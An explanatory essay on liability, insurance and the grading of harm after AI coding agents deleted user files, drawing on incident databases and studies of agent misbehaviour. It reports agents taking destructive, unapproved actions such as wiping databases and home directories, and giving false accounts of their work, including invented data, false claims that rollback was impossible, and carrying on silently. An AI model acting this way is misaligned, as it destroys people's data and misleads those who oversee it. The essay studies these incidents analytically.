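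Photos with no surviving copy are a harder case, because there is no restoration bill to claim. The directive requires compensation for material loss but leaves non-material losses, such as distress, to each country's law. If a defect had caused an agent to delete the recordings, someone in Ben's position might prove the whole case and still receive very little.

Vendors can't use their terms to limit liability under the directive, so a €100 ceiling would not apply. But the owner has to prove that the product was defective, and a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the owner's own fault contributed to the damage. A vendor would surely argue that an owner who ran the agent with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` was at fault.

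Which rules apply depends on when the product reached the market, so a deletion in 2027 could still fall under the old ones. However, an update that substantially modifies the product counts as a new release. Vendors and users will probably disagree about whether putting a new model into an old coding tool is a substantial modification.

### How common insurance policies treat data

Many American insurers use standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO). Its 2012 commercial property form covers electronic data only as an extra, paying to replace or restore it up to a default limit of $2,500 a year. If the business doesn't restore the data, the insurer values the loss at the price of blank media, even if the data was irreplaceable.

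The form also excludes damage that results when an employee, or an entity hired to modify or maintain the system, manipulates it. ISO wrote this exclusion before coding agents existed. An insurer could argue that an agent is an entity hired to modify the system, and the owner could respond that using a program is not hiring an entity.

A freelancer whose agent deletes a client's database would probably not be covered by general liability insurance. This insurance covers harm to other people, but ISO's 2013 form does not treat electronic data as tangible property and separately excludes claims for its loss.

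Cyber insurance is a better fit. These policies commonly pay to restore or recreate data, but some pay only after an attack or security failure, which does not include an agent mishandling its own user's request. A business that uses agents would be better served by a policy that also covers system failure and operator error. If the data can't be recovered, such policies often pay only for the work of determining that.

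### A proposal for automatic payouts

In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) argue that users who want compensation now depend on slow human decisions and on logs that the vendor holds, and that the payments are unrelated to their losses. They call Masad's refund a matter of goodwill.

Under their scheme, the vendor writes a promise as a rule a program can check, such as "no destructive actions without permission", and deposits a fixed payout in a blockchain contract. While the agent works, software records every tool call with its inputs and reported result, and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the log after each entry. If the vendor later alters those entries, the fingerprint won't match.

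A user who suspects a violation posts a bond and files a claim. The vendor then has three days to give the log to an independent verifier, who applies the rule to it. The user gets the payout if the agent broke the rule, or if the log is missing or altered. Otherwise the vendor keeps the bond.

A log like this would have helped in several of the 2025 cases. It would have recorded the results of the agent's queries to Lemkin's database, which might have shown whether the records were already missing before the command ran. But no log could have listed what was in the deleted home directories.

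Approvals could also mislead the verifier. Docker suggests that Wolak approved a command without being warned what it would expand to. A log would show a valid approval for that exact command, so the verifier would count a rule requiring permission as followed. A rule limiting the agent to certain folders might catch the deletion, but only if the program worked out the real path.

In tests on three sets of benchmark tasks, the scheme detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. After Hua and colleagues changed the agents to record permissions and security-relevant actions in a structured form, the detection rate rose to 79.8%, with a false-positive rate of 7.4%. If 50 of 1,000 sessions contained a violation and every user filed a claim, the scheme would pay about 40 claims correctly and about 70 by mistake. The bond should discourage many of those claims. The tests covered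 all sorts of violations, so the rates for deletions alone could be quite different.

The scheme deals with the slow decisions and the vendor's control of the logs, but the payouts would still be unrelated to the losses. The vendor fixes the amount before the session starts, when nobody knows what the agent might delete, and the program doesn't check whether the data came back. If the promise covered Ana's `build` folder, she would get the full payout for files her software regenerated in two minutes. Ben approved the deletion of his mother's recordings, so he would get nothing and might lose his bond.

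## How commentators and incident databases graded the losses

The vendors did not say how serious the 2025 deletions were, so journalists, programmers and the editors of incident databases made their own assessments. They mostly judged the agent, the company that made it or the user who ran it, and few of them considered the lost data.

### What the commentary judged

Headlines about the Replit deletion focused on the agent's behaviour. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1152*, lists five news articles. All five headlines report the deletion. Four also mention lies or invented data, and the fifth quotes the agent's confession. None mentions that Lemkin got the database back, although The Register reported this in the body of its article.

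Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, also focuses on false statements but treats them as a technical fault. According to the summary, both July agents generated plausible but false information and then based further actions on it.

Programmers were more inclined to blame the user. In the Hacker News thread about Gemini CLI, which frontpage reproduces, michaelt compared coding agents to rockets that a company keeps launching until they stop exploding. He or she was bewildered that anyone would connect a live database to such an agent. On the discussion site Tildes, under the headline *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*, a user named Greg mocked the idea of giving such an unpredictable system full access to critical infrastructure.

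Others blamed the design of the tools. In the Hacker News thread, theshrike79 wanted Gemini CLI to have a switch that stopped it from editing anything when it was only supposed to plan. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly argued that an agent with a false picture of the disk can't be trusted to repair the damage, since the same error would affect the repair. The post recommends keeping logs of every operation, older versions of the data and read-only backups, all outside the agent's control.

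Commentators judged the lost data itself least often. The Stack came close when it dismissed the Replit affair, but it was judging the app. In roughly the first 50 comments of the Hacker News thread, people argued about whether a model can feel shame, lie or explain its own mistakes, and nobody asked what Gupta's files had contained. One commenter, dkersten, did assess a loss of their own. Claude had deleted some of their database code, which was "not a big deal" because the project wasn't serious and Git had a copy. The comment covers both how much the files mattered and whether copies survived, which almost all the coverage of the main cases left out.

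When writers did mention the state of the data, they could get it badly wrong. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) said on 23 July that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost. Lemkin had reported the successful rollback four days earlier, in the series of posts that Hackaday recommended for "his recovery efforts".

### Apologies as headlines and as evidence

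The agents' confessions were easy to quote. Tom's Hardware used "catastrophic error in judgment" in its headline, and WinBuzzer's headline described Gemini CLI confessing to a "catastrophic" failure. The first comment in the Hacker News thread about Gupta's files is just the agent's apology.

The AI Incident Database entry on Gemini CLI uses the agent's apology as evidence that the loss was permanent. Its description states that the tool "permanently deleted" the files and ends by saying that the AI acknowledged an "unacceptable, irreversible failure". "Acknowledged" implies that the failure was already known to be irreversible. But the agent had also written that it couldn't search outside the project folder, so it couldn't know whether a copy existed elsewhere.

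Some Hacker News users thought it was pointless to ask an agent why it had done something. One of them, nullc, suggested testing this by showing a model an invented history of actions and asking why it took them. The model will give reasons for things it never did. Another user, gpm, replied that a model can still read a long log faster than a person and point to the step that went wrong. Both points are sound, so an agent may help an assessor find the destructive command, but its apology is not evidence of what happened to the files.

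Agents also apologised less often than the headlines suggest. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files. Where a report described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, apologised in 21% and made false claims about what had happened in 11%.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

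People who judge a deletion usually know how it ended, and this can distort their judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes the decision seem better or worse depending on how it turned out, even if they know exactly what the decision-maker knew.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in a 1975 paper, which a healthcare journal reprinted in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In one experiment, participants read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. One group didn't learn how the war ended, while each of the others read that a particular outcome had occurred. On average, the group that didn't know the ending gave a British victory a chance of about 34%, and the group that read that the British had won gave it about 57%. In a second experiment,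 participants who knew the outcome had to answer as if they didn't, and they still overestimated how likely it had seemed.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments and two failures. The success was a 2021 study in which Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 participants. One of the failures was a preregistered 2025 study, meaning the researchers had committed to their methods in advance.

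*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies with undergraduates. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision more favourably if the patient survived than if he died, although the odds were the same. Yet those who were asked agreed that the outcome shouldn't affect their ratings.

The first of those studies had only 20 participants, and each rated both successes and failures. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it in a preregistered online study with 692 people. They showed different outcomes to different people, so nobody could compare the two versions, and found outcome bias again. The evidence for outcome bias is therefore better than the evidence from Fischhoff's original design, though how people rate an imaginary surgeon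 may not predict how they judge a coding agent.

#### When the data comes back

A recovery can make a reckless deletion look minor. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* wrote that, "luckily", the rollback had prevented complete disaster. The word is fair, because the agent later said a rollback was impossible, so there is no reason to think it was relying on one when it ran the command. The recovery shouldn't improve anyone's opinion of that command.

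The recovery at Replit was partly due to a rollback feature its engineers had built, so the company deserves some credit for limiting the damage. It also deserves criticism for letting development work reach the live records.

#### When the data is gone

A total loss can make a reasonable risk look foolish. Suppose Maya lets an agent tidy her computer to save an hour. If the chance that it deletes her photos is 1 in 10,000, and they are worth £2,000 to her, the risk costs her 20p on average. Taking it is sensible, but one in 10,000 people like her will lose their photos and may post about it. If the chance is 1 in 20, the risk costs her £100 on average, and taking it is probably a mistake even if the photos survive.

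In 2025 nobody knew which of these figures was closer to the truth, so comments from before a deletion are better evidence of what users could have known than comments from after it. In July, three months before Claude Code wiped Wolak's files, lordgrenville asked on Hacker News why Gupta was confident that Claude would not delete his files too. Several people replied that Claude had already deleted some of theirs. Another commenter, SAI_Peregrinus, pointed out that an agent can delete a project's Git history as easily as any other file. This happened to the developer who lost 48,218 files in September 2026.

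These warnings show what experienced programmers knew, but they are weaker evidence about the photographer, who knew only a little code and might never have read Hacker News.

Michaelt's rocket comparison is also unfair to Lemkin in one respect. The Register noted that the product he was using was advertised as "The safest place for vibe coding", and the product itself connected the agent to the live database. But Lemkin had seen the agent overwrite data several days before the deletion, so even without hindsight he had good reason to keep a separate copy of anything he needed.

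### What the incident databases record

An entry in the AI Incident Database has a description, a date, editors' notes, the companies and people involved, and links to news reports. The entries on Replit, Gemini CLI and Antigravity have no fields for what the data was worth, which files were missing or whether anyone recovered them.

The OECD's monitor has fields for the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the principles at stake. Its entries *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* and *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* both classify the harm as "Economic/Property", as does the Replit entry, but none of the three gives a value for the loss.

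| Deletion | AI Incident Database on the loss | OECD monitor on the loss | What fuller accounts add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | "Significant data loss", with recovery delayed by the agent's false claim | Permanent | The rollback restored the database |
| Gemini CLI | Files "permanently deleted"; attempts to revert failed | Irreversible | No report that anyone tried recovery software |
| Antigravity | Recovery "largely failed", according to the user | Irreversible | Most of the deleted files were on another drive |

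The AI Incident Database's wording on Antigravity is the most careful, because it attributes the claim that recovery failed to the user and doesn't describe the failure as complete. The entry still omits the copies on the other drive, although the editors created it four months after the deletion and linked it to the Register article that mentions those copies.

Its Replit entry mentions a delayed recovery and significant data loss but doesn't specify what was still missing after the rollback. It also lists "end users of the SaaStr database" among those harmed, although the July coverage identified no outside users.

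A program classified the Replit and Antigravity cases using MIT's categories of AI risk. It gave both the same labels: a lack of capability or robustness, caused by AI, unintentional and after release. The labels describe only the cause, so the Replit database, which was recovered within about a day, got the same ones as the Antigravity drive, which still had files missing.

The database's editors have a reason to focus on causes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) says the collection's purpose is to prevent recurrence. To prevent another deletion, an engineer needs to know how the command reached the wrong folder, but not how much the owner valued the files. The entries also have a revision history and a way to submit new reports, so the editors could later record that files were recovered.

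#### How the OECD monitor produces an entry

Language models write most of the OECD's entries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service first groups articles about the same event. OpenAI models then classify the event by whether it caused harm, could have caused harm or is unrelated. Another model writes the title and summary from three articles, which the system selects by their outlets' national rankings.

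The model writes the summary when the OECD adds the incident to the monitor. The system collects further articles for four days, and any that appear later are likely to go into a separate entry. News that an owner recovered deleted files after a week would therefore probably not reach the original entry. The Replit entry still described the loss as permanent in November 2026, but the four-day limit doesn't fully explain that error, because Lemkin announced the recovery the day after the deletion came to light.

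The OECD states that it doesn't independently verify the information in the monitor. "Irreversible" in these entries therefore means that a model found the word in news articles or inferred it from them.

The Gemini CLI entry also combines Gupta's deletion with a security flaw that let outsiders extract data. According to the summary, Google issued urgent patches for "these AI-induced harms". A reader could conclude that Google had responded to Gupta's loss, but the patches probably addressed the security flaw.

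### Severity scales and missing figures

Some researchers have graded the severity of incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* describes an older scheme used in the database, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Two people classified each incident independently, and one field recorded its total financial cost if a report had stated or estimated it.

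CSET developed and applied its harm classification between June 2022 and June 2024, ending a year before the Replit deletion. If the work had continued, an annotator looking for Lemkin's financial cost would have found little except his usage charges.

The severity scale would also have been hard to apply. "Negligible" harm means a minor inconvenience or expense that is easy to remedy, which fits a database restored by rollback. But "minor" harm includes limited damage to property that "occurred or nearly occurred", and the permanent loss of Lemkin's records nearly occurred. Counting near misses is useful to safety researchers, who want to know what might happen next time, but an owner who needs to know the actual loss would have to check a separate field that distinguishes near misses from harm.

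The newer MIT *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate each incident from negligible to catastrophic in 13 categories. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an earlier version with ten categories, including property damage and financial loss. In that version, the model first summarized the reported harms, then rated them in a second request. This request left out the reports' commentary, which Mylius had found led to misclassifications.

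That step should reduce the influence of a dramatic apology, but it can't correct a factual error. If the summary wrongly lists permanent data loss, the model will rate the incident as if the data were permanently lost. Mylius's spot checks suggested that the model's rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. According to the tracker's current page, its ratings agree with an expert consensus about as closely as two experts agree with each other.

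The main problem with the tracker's ratings for financial loss is that "negligible" includes incidents with no reported financial harm. If nobody asked the photographer what his missing files were worth, his financial loss could get the same rating as a loss of a few dollars.

The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria. Seven are mandatory, including the severity of the impact. A required severity grade would be better than none, but whoever fills in the form will still need the owner's account of what is missing.

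### The study of 290 reports about files

Zhong and colleagues came closer to measuring loss, because they recorded whether the owner could recover. They collected 290 reports dating from February 2024 to March 2026, 205 of them from GitHub bug trackers and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

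The researchers classed 158 of the reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The damage figures come from the 207 reports in the first two groups. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and then reviewed the agent's work.

Writing over files was slightly more common than deleting them, at 44% and 39% of cases, and the other 17% were leaks of secrets such as passwords. Among the reports that described the prospects for recovery, the results were:

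| Recovery | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Easy, for example with one Git command | 31% |
| Possible with substantial effort, for example from backups | 29% |
| Impossible for part of the data | 17% |
| Impossible for all of it | 23% |

The last two rows add up to 40%, but that total includes leaks, so it isn't the share of deleted files that owners lost for good. A leak is irreversible because the owner can't take back what an attacker has seen, such as a password, even if every file is intact. The researchers also worked from public reports and didn't examine the disks, so a report like Jacobs's on PocketOS, written before the data was recovered, could count as a permanent loss.

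The distinction between easy and effortful recovery helps in estimating the time and money needed for restoration, though the study gives no figures for either. The categories don't measure what the lost files were worth. They treat the loss of every file in a folder of old installers as total and the loss of one chapter of an unfinished book as partial. The rule about requested deletions would also exclude Ben, who approved the deletion of his mother's recordings.

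The location of the damage is a better clue to the value of what was lost. In 14% of cases, the agent damaged the user's own files outside the project. Those files are more likely than project files to include photographs and personal documents, but they could just as well be old downloads.

Zhong and colleagues counted the AI model as a cause in 168 of the 290 reports, the program that runs its commands in 218, and the user's review of those commands in 105. The numbers add up to more than 290 because many reports had several causes. The headlines about disobedient agents therefore focused on the model, which was a cause less often than the program that runs its commands.

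Zhong and colleagues had designed a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so they were looking for faults that better software could fix. They also counted failure to stop a bad command as a separate cause, so a high figure for faults in the surrounding program was likely.

### The 199 incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue

Wang and colleagues call their catalogue and testing system ROGUE-AI. They found their 253 reports in six rounds of web searches and verified 244 of them. Of the other nine, two conflicted with their sources and seven remained unconfirmed.

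Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 also met two further conditions. The agent chose the action that caused the harm, and reproducing the harm would not require training a model. Only 29 of the 199 rely on news reports alone. The 199 include 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, 28 incidents from vendors' own tests and 10 from reports on attack campaigns. The other 72 did harm in ordinary use, most often data loss (32 cases).

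Each incident has six labels: where the agent was working, why its action caused harm, whether there was an attacker, the type of harm, whether the agent made the decision, and whether a replication would need training. The same "data loss" label covers the Davidov family's photographs, more than 200 emails and Lemkin's database. The label doesn't show how much was recovered or how valuable it was, so nobody can calculate a total loss from the 32 cases.

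Wang and colleagues' more useful contribution is a way to judge a decision separately from its outcome. They rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline and ran current models on them repeatedly. In their Replit reconstruction, where the tests use the live database, models deleted the 1,206 invented records in about half of the sessions. In a control version where the tests used a temporary database, the records survived all 15 sessions.

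The shared database seems to have mattered more than the headlines about disobedience implied. Across all the rebuilt incidents, differences between the situations explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the models explained 2%. But in the Replit reconstruction, the agents destroy the records by running tests, whereas Lemkin's agent reported running a command that changes the database's structure. The reconstruction therefore shows that a shared database is dangerous, but it doesn't establish exactly what happened in July 2025.

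The experiment doesn't measure recovery either. A program checks the records at the end of each session, so a wiped database counts as harm even if the owner could restore it a minute later. That is appropriate for testing agents, but the results can't be used to estimate the loss from such a deletion.

### Which deletions become public

Wang and colleagues warn that their catalogue probably over-represents the incidents people like to write about. This effect could be large. Suppose agents cause 1,000 deletions, of which 900 are easily reversed and 100 are permanent. If 2% of the owners in the first group and 40% in the second post about it, there will be 18 reports of reversed deletions and 40 of permanent ones. A researcher who finds all 58 reports will conclude that 69% of deletions are permanent, although the true figure is 10%.

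The 40% in the file study may be too high for this reason, but nobody knows by how much. Reports in bug trackers could lower the figure, because developers also report small faults there. Some of the most expensive losses may never become public, because a company that has lost a client's records may prefer to settle privately.

Some losses are missing from the data because their owners haven't noticed them. Among the reports in Zhong and colleagues' study that made clear whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% involved users who noticed immediately, 10% involved users who noticed later, and 8% involved users who were still unaware. Most of that last group were cases where security researchers had reported a silent leak. A user who doesn't know that an old photograph is gone won't post about it, so the data would include very few ordinary deletions of this kind.

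The number of reports about each product is equally hard to interpret. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports in the file study, more than any other tool. Wang and colleagues think such counts probably reflect how many users a product has and how openly those users report problems. A researcher could not compare the products' risks without knowing how many sessions each one ran, or compare the losses without knowing what the owners had in their folders.
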